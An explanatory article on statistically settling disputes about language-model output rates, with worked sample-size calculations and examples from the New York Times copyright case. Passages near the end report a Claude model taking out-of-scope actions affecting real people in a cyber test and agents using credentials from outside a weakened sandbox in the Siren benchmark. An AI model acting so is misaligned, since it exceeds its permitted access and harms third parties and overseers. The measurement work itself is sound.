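# Judging disputed claims about a model's output probabilities from samples

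## State the disputed claim so that samples can settle it

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs, and some kinds of answer may appear only once in thousands or millions of runs. Developers, regulators and courts often need to know how likely a model is to give a particular kind of answer, such as instructions for making a weapon or a copy of a newspaper article. When two parties disagree about that probability, whoever must decide between them can usually run the model only a limited number of times. The methods for deciding come partly from statistics, which has long dealt with testing hypotheses and estimating rare events, and partly from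 theoretical computer science, where researchers study how a checker with few resources can get reliable answers from better-informed parties that may be lying.

None of these methods can settle a vague claim, and real disputes tend to begin with one. For example, in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both sides have presented figures that measure different things.

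### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contained 100 examples in which a version of GPT-4 had supposedly produced several paragraphs of Times text, according to Packet Storm's *OpenAI Accuses NYT Of Hacking ChatGPT To Set Up Copyright Suit*. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 filing that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts to generate the highly anomalous results" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024), and that people ordinarily can't get Times articles from ChatGPT at will.

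Both statements can be true, because "attempts" is ambiguous. Suppose there were 30,000 attempts. If the Times's consultant sent the same hundred prompts repeatedly, then 100 successes in 30,000 runs put the model's rate of copying on those prompts near 1 in 300. If the consultant instead kept rewriting the prompts until they worked, the 30,000 measures only how much searching that took, and the final prompts might reproduce the article on nearly every run. The prompts and outputs behind the exhibit would show which method the consultant used. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times hand them over.

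Meanwhile, the dispute had moved on to what ordinary users get. The Times and the other news publishers in the litigation asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, then resisted handing over even those. It objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case (OpenAI, 2025), and offered to search the sample itself and pick out the conversations that involved the publishers. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026), including her rejection of OpenAI's offer to do the searching (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator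 must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Privacy aside, the unrelated conversations are relevant because the dispute is about a rate, and they count toward the denominator. A count supplied by OpenAI would do just as well only if the publishers trusted its search.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favor without a trial. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public set of figures, but they are OpenAI's account, and the publishers dispute the record behind them.

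| Evidence | Prompts | What the experts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 20 million real conversations | Verbatim copying of the publishers' works | 24 cases, or 1.2 per million |
| OpenAI's test set | Prompts about 710 randomly selected works | Outputs with copying | 0 in more than 68,000 |
| OpenAI's adversarial study | More than 9,400 prompts meant to force copying from 19 works | Share of each work's text recovered | 2.3% on average |
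| Publishers' adversarial studies | More than 250 million prompts, partly to non-public models | Share of works recovered in part | Under 2.6% |

Of the two percentages at the bottom, one measures an amount of text, and the other is the fraction of works from which at least one of a great many prompts extracted something. Neither is a probability of copying, so neither can be compared directly with 1.2 per million.

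Even the figures for real use can't be compared directly. OpenAI also cites rates from the publishers' own experts, ranging from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News papers, without giving denominators. The Intercept's rate would mean 0.4 conversations in 20 million, so its expert must have divided by something other than 20 million conversations. Each expert was also looking for a different publisher's articles.

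Which of these quantities matters is a legal question that statistics cannot answer. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag, a copyright scholar who supports neither party, argues that the court should look at outputs under realistic conditions, which would favor the figures from real use. The court has not ruled on this question. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein admitted 56 such outside briefs on November 6, with the central question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, still open. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports that by late November the written arguments in the authors' branch of the litigation were complete and the hearing had no date.

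### The parts of a dispute about probability

Leaving the law aside, the case has three roles. The claimant asserts a probability, the challenger disputes it, and the verifier must decide between them with limited samples, money and time. On the question of ordinary use, OpenAI is the claimant, the publishers are the challenger, and the judge is the verifier. OpenAI and the publishers would swap roles if the statement being tested were "this prompt makes the model copy this article". Either side may be wrong or lying.

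The parties disagree about a feature of the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each possible output given a fixed prompt, model version and sampling settings. There are too many possible outputs for any computer to list, so the parties pick a target behavior, a yes-or-no property of an output, such as "contains a passage copied from a Times article". A grader, which may be a person or another model, reads each sampled output and labels it yes or no. In the Times case, the grader is an expert with a text-matching program. Graders make mistakes, and when the target behavior is rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real instances, a problem that needs separate treatment.

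Occasionally the dispute is about the whole distribution, for instance when a developer says that the model it gave the auditor is the one its customers use. The standard measure of difference is then the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any single event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If the distance is 0.01, the two models' rates for any behavior differ by at most one percentage point. A behavior with a rate of one in a million in one model could still have a rate of about one in a hundred in the other.

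Verifiers also differ in what they can do with the model.

- With sample access, the verifier can only draw outputs from the model, as any customer can.
- Prefix access lets the verifier fix the start of an output and sample what follows. If the model has already written "Sure, first you will need", how does it go on?
- Token-probability access shows the probability that the model gives to each next token, from which the verifier can work out the exact probability of a given text.
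- A verifier who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can do all of this and can also alter the model, for example to make a rare behavior common enough to study.

A verifier can do less with a file of chat logs than with any of these. The logs record samples that other people drew from prompts the verifier did not choose, and the verifier cannot rerun those prompts without separate access to the model.

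### One prompt, a test set, real use

The word "rate" hides three quantities, and people slide between them without noticing.

The simplest is the rate for one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it for harmful answers. Write c for the prompt, x for an output that the model draws in response, and h(x; c) for the grader's label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate is

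q(c) = Pr[h(x; c) = 1].

Only the model's own randomness enters here. The prompt stays put.

Averaging over a test set of m prompts gives (1/m) × [q(c₁) + … + q(cₘ)], which depends on which prompts the test set contains. The rate over real use is a weighted average, the sum of D(c) × q(c) over all prompts, where D(c) is the share of actual traffic that consists of prompt c.

Suppose a model shows some harmful behavior on exactly one prompt, and does so one time in ten. An auditor's test set of 1,000 prompts includes that prompt. Real users send it once in every ten million queries.

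- Rate for the prompt: 1 in 10.
- Average over the test set: 1 in 10,000.
- Rate over real use: 1 in 100 million.

A critic, an auditor and the developer could each publish a different one of these figures, and all three would be correct about the same model. The order of the figures can also change. If the prompt spreads on social media until it makes up one query in a thousand, the rate over real use rises to 1 in 10,000, even though the model has not changed.

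The choice of works in a test set can also affect the result without being noticed. OpenAI's expert found no copying in the outputs about 710 works. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of these were used in training, PPC Land reported. If the expert drew his 710 works evenly from the full list, then on OpenAI's own argument there is no evidence that the model trained on around 300 of them, and finding no copying of those shows little. A test set of the works most often repeated across the web would be more likely to reveal copying, but its average would not be the one true rate of copying either.

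You can learn almost nothing about a single prompt's rate from one answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful prompts to five safety-trained models. They first took one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 answers per prompt at random. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the prompts with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them in 10,000 draws. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are shares of prompts, so a prompt that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that produced 5,000, but they do show how many prompts that look safe have a rate above zero.

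The claim should include the sampling settings, because under strictly greedy decoding there is no randomness and every prompt has a rate of either 0 or 1. Wording matters about as much. The same researchers found that rewriting a query, with no intent to trick the model, could shift its rate by several orders of magnitude, so a rate for one prompt applies only to that exact wording.

Why bother about rates as low as one in a million? Because popular models answer so many queries. At one in a million and a million queries a day, the expected number of cases is one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day, if the queries are independent, is

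1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Angell and colleagues use the same example, but in a footnote they equate the chance of at least one case with the expected number of cases, and so get a chance of 1. The two are close only when the expected number is far below one. Over a week, the expected number is seven and the chance of at least one case is above 99.9%, so the practical conclusion still holds.

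The same arithmetic explains why both sides in the Times case can feel that the logs support them. A rate of 1.2 per million conversations is minute, as OpenAI says, but it also comes to 1,200 cases in every billion conversations.

### A claim that samples can decide

A claim is ready for testing when the parties can fill in every blank of something like this:

> When [model version] runs with [settings] on prompts drawn from [source], the probability that [grader] finds [behavior] in an output is at most [lower rate]. The challenger says the probability is at least [higher rate]. The verifier may reject a true claim with probability at most α and accept a false one with probability at most β.

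The version has to cover everything between the user and the answer, including filters. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million further logs from before the company installed a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The filter changes the output distribution that users sample from, even if the model behind it is the same. OpenAI also promised in 2024 to fix the bug that it said the Times had exploited for Exhibit J, so runs on today's ChatGPT would not test a claim about ChatGPT in 2023.

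A model's settings include the tools it can use. ChatGPT can copy an article because it was trained on the text or because it just fetched the page from the web, and a claim that doesn't distinguish between the two won't satisfy either side.

The definition of the behavior needs a threshold that a stranger could apply. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words long. Requiring fifty consecutive words would therefore leave no matches, while requiring only ten might produce many more. Either threshold is honest if the person testing the claim chooses it before seeing the matches.

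The verifier needs a gap between the claimed rate and the challenger's rate. If the claim is "at most one in a million" and the challenge is "more than one in a million", no finite sample can distinguish a rate of exactly one in a million from one slightly above it. The narrower the gap, the more samples the verifier needs. For the chat logs, the parties might have settled on a claim of at most 1 per million conversations and a challenge of at least 10 per million, with α and β both at 5%.

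The two error allowances correspond to two guarantees that computer scientists require of proof systems, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − α if the claim is true, with the rate at or below the lower figure. Soundness means that the verifier accepts with probability at most β if the claim is false, with the rate at or above the higher figure. In statistical terms, if the claim is the null hypothesis, α is the type I error and β is the type II error. The allowances need not be equal, and β should be much smaller than α where accepting a false claim means that a dangerous model goes on sale.

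Neither guarantee covers a rate inside the gap. Suppose the 20 million conversations were a fair sample and the verifier's rule was to accept OpenAI's claim if there were fewer than 60 cases of copying. A true rate of 1 per million would produce about 20 cases and a true rate of 10 per million about 200, so the rule would hardly ever err at either rate. The expert found 24 cases, so the verifier would accept the claim. But the true rate might well be 1.2 per million, which would make the claim strictly false. Accepting the claim therefore rules out a rate of 10 per million without showing that the rate is as low as 1 per million.

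Where the gap lies determines who bears the risk of a wrong verdict. Suppose a regulator tolerates a harmful behavior in up to one output in a million. If the gap lies below the limit, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, any model at or over the limit will almost certainly fail, and some models slightly under it will fail too. The developer then bears the risk and has to build in a margin. If the gap lies above the limit, from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, the challenger or the public bears the risk, because every compliant model will very probably pass, along with some that exceed the limit by a factor of two or five.

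For rare and serious harms, the burden of proof belongs with the party that asserts the low rate, usually the developer. The developer knows the model better than the challenger does and, unlike the challenger, can lower the rate. However, this places the gap at lower rates, where a test needs more samples, so a developer with a good model may have to pay for a longer test to prove it.

### Fresh samples under a fixed plan

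Once the claim is stated, each party will offer the verifier its own evidence. The verifier should hesitate to treat this evidence as a measurement, even when every item is genuine.

Exhibit J contains only successes, so it can't establish a rate without the number of failures. It is just as easy to select a sample that contains no cases of a behavior the model does produce. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A batch of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no cases, so a claimant who draws five batches and presents only the one with the fewest cases has a 90% chance of showing a batch with none. A challenger can inflate the rate by choosing when to stop. If the challenger samples until the first case appears and then reports one case in however many draws it took, the reported rate will average about 7 in 1,000, seven times the true rate. The outputs in these examples are all real,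 and the distortion comes entirely from decisions made after looking at the data.

Handing over data under a court order does not remove the problem, as the dispute over the 20 million conversations shows. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began. They also allege that it replaced about a tenth of the sample the parties had selected, partly because of deletions and partly because of a processing error. They say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, and that OpenAI then made 19 billion redactions, after which Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* maintains that the company complied with the order and removed details to protect its users. It also says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after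 OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this.

Replacing a tenth of the sample could matter a lot at a rate of 1.2 per million, though it would not matter much at ordinary rates. If copying was ten times as common in the two million conversations that dropped out as in the rest, they would have held about 24 cases, as many as the expert found in the entire sample. People who delete their conversations may not be a random selection of users.

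So the verifier writes a sampling plan before drawing new samples. The plan specifies the number of draws or the rule for stopping, the source of the prompts and the random seed that selects them, the grader and its threshold, the treatment of errors and refusals, and the count at which the claim fails. Both parties see the plan and can object to it before the first draw. The developer should not see the prompts until the model version is frozen, since it could otherwise patch the model for those prompts alone. The plan also binds the verifier, who may otherwise be tempted to change the word count slightly after seeing the first matches.

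For rates over real use, a verifier can draw new outputs but cannot collect new prompts from 2023's users, and the developer holds the record of what those users typed. The best available procedure is for the developer to commit to a complete index of its logs, the verifier to supply the random seed that selects entries, and the selected prompts to be run again on the preserved model version. The verifier still depends on the developer to make the index complete and to keep the old model working, and a preservation order cannot restore logs or a model that have already been deleted.

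The parties' own samples still have one reliable use, which is to refute a claim that the model never does something. A single genuine example is enough, and checking it takes little work if the verifier can run the same prompt on the same version of the model.

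## Choose how many samples to draw for a single behavior

A sampling plan must specify a number of draws or a stopping rule, and the right number depends on what the parties disagree about. Estimating a common rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 outputs. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million, and telling one in a million from two in a million takes about 16 million. These figures apply when the grader labels every output correctly and the outputs are independent. Outputs are often not independent when a test runs the same scenario many times.

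### Estimating a rate to within a fixed margin

Suppose that neither party has a definite figure in mind and the verifier just wants to know the rate. The verifier draws n outputs, the grader labels each one 1 or 0, and the fraction of ones is the estimate. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that this estimate is off by e or more:

Pr[|estimate − true rate| ≥ e] ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²).

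Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the error the verifier will tolerate, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

A margin of e = 0.01 with δ = 0.05 requires 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 outputs. Increasing confidence by cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles that number, but halving the margin quadruples it.

Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true rate is, so the verifier can use it before knowing anything about the model. It is impractical for rare behaviors because the margin has to be about as small as the rate itself, and e = 0.000001 would require 1.8 trillion outputs. Most of those outputs are unnecessary, because the bound allows for the worst-case variance. A label that equals 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2 and about 250,000 times smaller at q = 0.000001.

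The precision of an estimated rate for a rare behavior depends on how many cases turn up. With k cases, and k not too small, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimated rate. A hundred cases therefore give a standard error of about 10% of the rate, whether they came from 100,000 outputs or 100 million. To estimate a one-in-a-million rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, a verifier needs about 96 cases, and so about 96 million outputs.

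### Ruling out a rate when no case appears

Often the verifier only needs to know that the rate of a behavior is below some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance that the behavior never appears in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so if the behavior never appears in 3/p outputs, a rate of p or more is ruled out at 95% confidence. For a limit of one in a million, this takes 3 million outputs, or 6.9 million at 99.9% confidence.

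OpenAI's test set in the Times case had no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Even if all the outputs were independent, that would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in 68,000, or 44 per million. The 24 cases in 20 million chat logs, about 1.2 per million, are much stronger evidence of a low rate on the prompts they cover, even though they look worse for OpenAI than finding none.

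The 3/p rule limits the chance of accepting a false claim, but not the chance of rejecting a true one. Suppose the claimed limit is one in a million and the model's true rate is one in ten million. A sample of 3 million outputs will still contain at least one case of the behavior 26% of the time, and the model will fail. To pass 95% of the time, its true rate would have to be 58 times lower than the limit.

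The verifier can reduce the chance of failing a good model by drawing more outputs and allowing a few cases of the behavior. In each row below, a model that shows the behavior in one in a million outputs has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Cases allowed | Outputs needed | Rate at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1 in 58 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 1 in 13 million |
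| 2 | 6.3 million | 1 in 7.7 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 22 | 31.4 million | 1 in 2 million |

### Telling two rates apart

The last row of the table is a test of one rate against its double. Write p for the claimant's rate and 2p for the challenger's, with a 5% chance of error on each side. After n outputs the verifier expects np cases if the claimant is right and 2np if the challenger is. Each count will scatter around its expected value by about its square root, so the verifier needs the two expected values to be far enough apart for a cutoff to fit between them:

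2np − np = 1.645 × (√(np) + √(2np)).

A normal variable is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. Solving gives np ≈ 15.8, or about 16/p outputs. An exact calculation gives 15.7/p, with the verifier accepting the claim if it sees 22 cases or fewer.

The number of draws needed rises steeply as the claimed rate and the challenger's rate get closer. If the claim is at most 1 per million conversations and the challenger says at least 10 per million, 630,000 fair and independent draws would be enough, with the claim failing at the third case. If the challenger says only that the rate is 10% higher than claimed, the verifier needs about 1,100/p draws, where p is the claimed rate. For a claimed rate of one in a million, that is more than a billion draws.

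Real claims are ranges, such as "at most p" and "at least 2p". Planning for rates of exactly p and 2p is enough, because a model with a rate below p or above 2p is easier to judge than a model at either end. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats the general problem, in which each side's hypothesis is a set of distributions. It uses least favorable distributions, which are a pair, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. Here the pair is p and 2p.

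### Why rare events cost 1/p

Every sample size for a rare behavior so far has been some constant divided by p. The reason is a general law about telling two known distributions apart, and it uses a measure of difference called the Hellinger distance. Its square is

H²(P, Q) = ½ × Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) × Q(x)),

where the sums run over all possible outcomes x. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. (Some authors leave out the ½.) The number of samples needed to tell P from Q, with a total error probability of δ, is on the order of

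log(1/δ) / H²(P, Q).

The upper bound on the number of samples takes only a few lines to prove. Call Σ √(P(x) × Q(x)), which equals 1 − H², the overlap between P and Q. The probabilities of independent samples multiply, so the overlap between the two distributions over n samples is (1 − H²)^n. The best test picks whichever distribution makes the data more likely, and its two error probabilities add up to the sum, over all possible data sets, of the smaller of the two likelihoods. The smaller of two likelihoods is never more than the square root of their product, so the error probabilities add up to at most (1 − H²)^n. This is at most exp(−nH²), so n = ln(1/δ)/H² samples are enough. A similar argument shows that the error probabilities add up to at least half the square of the n-sample overlap, so for small δ every test needs at least about half as many samples.

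When a rare behavior has rates p and 2p, the outputs that show it contribute ½ × (√(2p) − √p)² ≈ 0.086p to H². The other outputs contribute almost nothing, since 1 − p and 1 − 2p are nearly equal. H² is therefore proportional to p, and the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/p. For rates of zero and p, H² is about p/2, so the number of samples is again proportional to 1/p.

The total variation distance between two rates doesn't determine how many samples are needed to tell them apart. Rates of 0 and 1% are 0.01 apart in total variation, and so are rates of 50% and 51%. But with errors of 5%, the first pair takes about 300 samples to separate and the second about 27,000. The total variation distance between two sets of n samples depends on more than the distance for one sample, whereas the overlap for n samples is the one-sample overlap raised to the nth power.

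Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, extended the law to unequal error allowances. Their formula is correct up to constant factors when both allowances are at most 1/8. It covers disputes where wrongly clearing a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly failing a safe one. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) gives a test that still works if the real distribution differs slightly, in Hellinger distance, from both of the stated distributions, and that needs only a constant factor more samples than the best test.

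The 1/p law applies to a verifier who sees only yes-or-no labels on outputs from ordinary sampling. Methods that need fewer samples than this require additional information or access, such as token probabilities or prefix access.

### Intervals for small counts

After sampling, the verifier should report a range of rates consistent with the count. The textbook range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it assumes that the count is roughly normally distributed, which isn't true for small counts.

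The failure is most obvious at zero cases. The estimated standard error is then zero too, so the formula gives a range from 0 to 0, which would imply that the behavior is impossible even after only ten samples. With one case in 1,000 outputs, the range is about −0.1% to 0.3%, even though a rate can't be negative. The ranges also miss the true rate far too often. If the expected number of cases is one, there is a 37% chance of seeing none and reporting 0 to 0, so an interval with a nominal error rate of 5% misses the true rate more than a third of the time.

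The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, doesn't use the normal curve. Given k cases in n outputs, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer cases would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur with the same probability. For one case in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, though at small counts they are often wider than they need to be.

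In a test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The estimated rate is 21%, with an exact interval from 10% to 36%. This interval is narrow enough to reject a claim that such actions are rare in this exercise. But if a later model did the same in 5 of 43 runs, the samples would be far too few to show whether it was any better.

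For the 24 cases in 20 million chat logs, the exact interval is 0.77 to 1.79 per million, if the logs are a fair sample of independent conversations. The interval includes rates below and above 1 per million, so a claim of "at most 1 per million" could be true or false.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of draws in advance can be wasteful. If ten cases turn up in the first million outputs, you have little reason to draw another 15 million to decide whether the rate is one or two per million. In the 1940s Abraham Wald worked out how to stop early while still controlling the error rates.

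His sequential test keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the challenger's rate divided by their probability under the claimant's. For p against 2p, the test works as follows.

1. Start the score at 0.
2. Whenever an output shows the behavior, add ln(2p/p) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
3. Whenever an output does not, add ln((1 − 2p)/(1 − p)), which is about −p.
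4. If the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), stop and reject the claim. With both errors at 5%, this threshold is ln 19 ≈ 2.94.
5. If the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), here −2.94, stop and accept it.
6. Otherwise draw another output.

At one in a million, each case therefore adds 0.69 and each million clean outputs subtract 1. If the first case turns up after 1.1 million outputs and the second after 2 million, the score after the second case is −0.61. If no third case appears, the score reaches −2.94 at 4.33 million outputs and the verifier accepts the claim. With no cases, the test would have ended at 2.94 million. The challenger needs at least five cases to win, and five are enough only if they all turn up in the first 520,000 outputs.

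The average length of the test is the expected final score divided by the expected change per output. If the claimant is right, the test ends near −2.94 with probability 95% and near 2.94 with probability 5%, so the final score averages −2.65. Each output changes the score by p × ln 2 − p = −0.307p on average, so the test takes about 2.65/(0.307p) = 8.6/p outputs. If the rate is 2p, the average change is 2p × ln 2 − p = 0.386p, and the test takes about 6.9/p outputs. Both figures ignore the small amount by which the last case of the behavior can carry the score past the threshold. Either way, the test takes about half of the 15.7/p outputs that the fixed test needs.

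However, the test saves samples only on average. If the true rate is about 1.44p, inside the gap, the score on average moves in neither direction, and the average length rises to around 12.5/p samples. Some runs will take far more samples than the fixed test. A verifier with a limited budget should set a maximum number of samples in advance and say what happens if the test reaches it.

### Stopping when the data look favorable

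Unlike ordinary tests and intervals, Wald's thresholds account for the verifier checking the score after every output. Suppose a verifier repeats an ordinary two-sided 5% test as the sample grows and stops at the first significant result. The chance of rejecting a true claim is about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

The 3/p rule is just as easy to abuse. Restarting the count each time the behavior appears is like drawing several batches and presenting only the cleanest. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, a claimant who does this will get 3 million consecutive outputs without the behavior after drawing about 19 million on average.

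In a dispute, though, both parties have good reasons to check the results as samples come in. The challenger may want to extend a test the model narrowly passed, and the claimant may want to end one that is clearly going well. Betting-style tests allow both without pushing the false positive rate above its chosen limit.

To test a claim that the rate is at most p, the verifier starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly p. One such bet doubles the money whenever a case appears and multiplies it by (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) whenever one doesn't. The expected multiplier is 1 if the rate is exactly p and less than 1 if the rate is lower, so the verifier cannot expect to make money while the claim is true. The total at any time is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true.

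The verifier rejects the claim if the dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars, or $20 at α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, the verifier rejects a true claim with probability at most α, however often they check the total and whatever makes them stop. If a verifier who stops at $20 had more than a 1/20 chance of getting there, their expected final total would exceed $1, which is impossible with fair or unfavorable bets.

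The multipliers in this example are the likelihood ratios that Wald used. If the true rate is 2p, the verifier's money reaches $20 after about 7.8/p outputs on average. The verifier may also change the size of the bet as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before the next output. Poorly sized bets make the test slower, but the 5% guarantee still holds.

A single bet can only refute the claim, so it can never clear a model that is within its limit. To clear the model, the verifier runs a second bet against the challenger's rate. More generally, the verifier can bet against every possible rate at once and keep the rates that no bet has yet refuted. The rates kept after each output form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. Each interval is usually wider than an exact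 interval computed once at a sample size fixed in advance, but either party can stop, continue or pay for more samples at any point.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies this method to a billing dispute. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, but there is more than one way to split the same text into tokens. A model might generate "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, and a dishonest provider could report seven. The customer sees only the text, so they can't tell which count is right.

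Their auditor has access to token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to produce exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported number. The difference, E, averages zero if the provider is honest. The evidence, M, starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by 1 + λE, where λ is the size of the bet. The auditor flags the provider as soon as M exceeds 1/α. If a provider added two tokens to every answer and λ were 0.05, M would grow by about 10% per answer and pass 20 after 32 answers, ignoring chance variation. If λ is too large, one very negative E could push M below zero, where the guarantee no longer holds.

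In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit caught the dishonest reporting policies after fewer than about 70 answers, while keeping the chance of falsely flagging an honest provider below 5%. It needed so few answers because padding leaves some evidence in a large share of them. Auditing for a one-in-a-million behavior with the same betting scheme would still take millions of outputs, since nearly all of them carry almost no evidence.

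### A published comparison of three models

Developers often publish rates for several models side by side, and readers rank the models by them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported how often the model had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

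How many runs would it take to show that Mythos 5.2 really has a lower rate than Opus 5.5? A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The usual formula for the number of independent runs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the result is about 120,000 runs for each model. With rates of 3.1% and 39%, it is only 17, but samples that small require an exact test, which needs about 21 runs for each model.

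These figures appear to come from Siren, a test that *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described two weeks later. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known hole and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. It has just over 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026). If each model ran every scenario once, 3.1% and 3.3% correspond to about 53 and 56 scenarios. The difference of 0.2 percentage points would then have a standard error of 0.6 points, and a test of that size would detect a real difference this small only about 6% of the time. So the figures show a large improvement over Mythos 5 but don't justify ranking Mythos 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5.

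The comparison might be somewhat better than this, because both models presumably faced the same scenarios. The verifier can then look only at the scenarios in which one model used the outside resource and the other did not. If the models differed in 1% of scenarios, about 20,000 scenarios in total would be enough to detect the 0.2-point difference. The verifier can do this if the developer publishes the result for each scenario instead of just two percentages.

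Siren's stricter measure counts only cases where the model used an outside resource without any reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed. Yang gives rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Distinguishing 0.6% from 1.6% takes about 1,700 independent runs per model, so Siren is just about big enough to separate the best of these newer models from the worst, but too small to rank those in between.

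The strict rate fell to 0% for five models when Anthropic combined several protections, including clearer instructions and a check on each action before it ran. By the 3/p rule, finding zero cases in 1,700 independent runs would rule out a rate above about 1 in 570. Anthropic warns that the rates in these tempting scenarios are not the probabilities of the behavior in real use.

### Why repeated runs of one scenario count for less

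A developer who needs 120,000 runs and has 1,700 scenarios could run each scenario about 70 times, but whether this works depends on which rate is in dispute.

If the claim is only about those 1,700 scenarios, the repeats are fully useful, because the only uncertainty is the model's randomness within each scenario, and every further run reduces it. But if the scenarios stand for a wider population, such as all the insecure sandboxes an agent might encounter, another 1,700 would have given a different average, and repeating the same ones can't reduce that uncertainty.

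Let m be the number of runs per scenario, and let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if the model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in the others. The variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the effective sample size. If ρ = 0.5 and the developer runs each of the 1,700 scenarios 100 times, the 170,000 runs are equivalent to about 3,400 independent runs. More repetitions would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. An effective sample size of 120,000 from 1,700 scenarios would require ρ to be below about 0.014, which is unlikely if a model finds some of the holes easily and others not at all.

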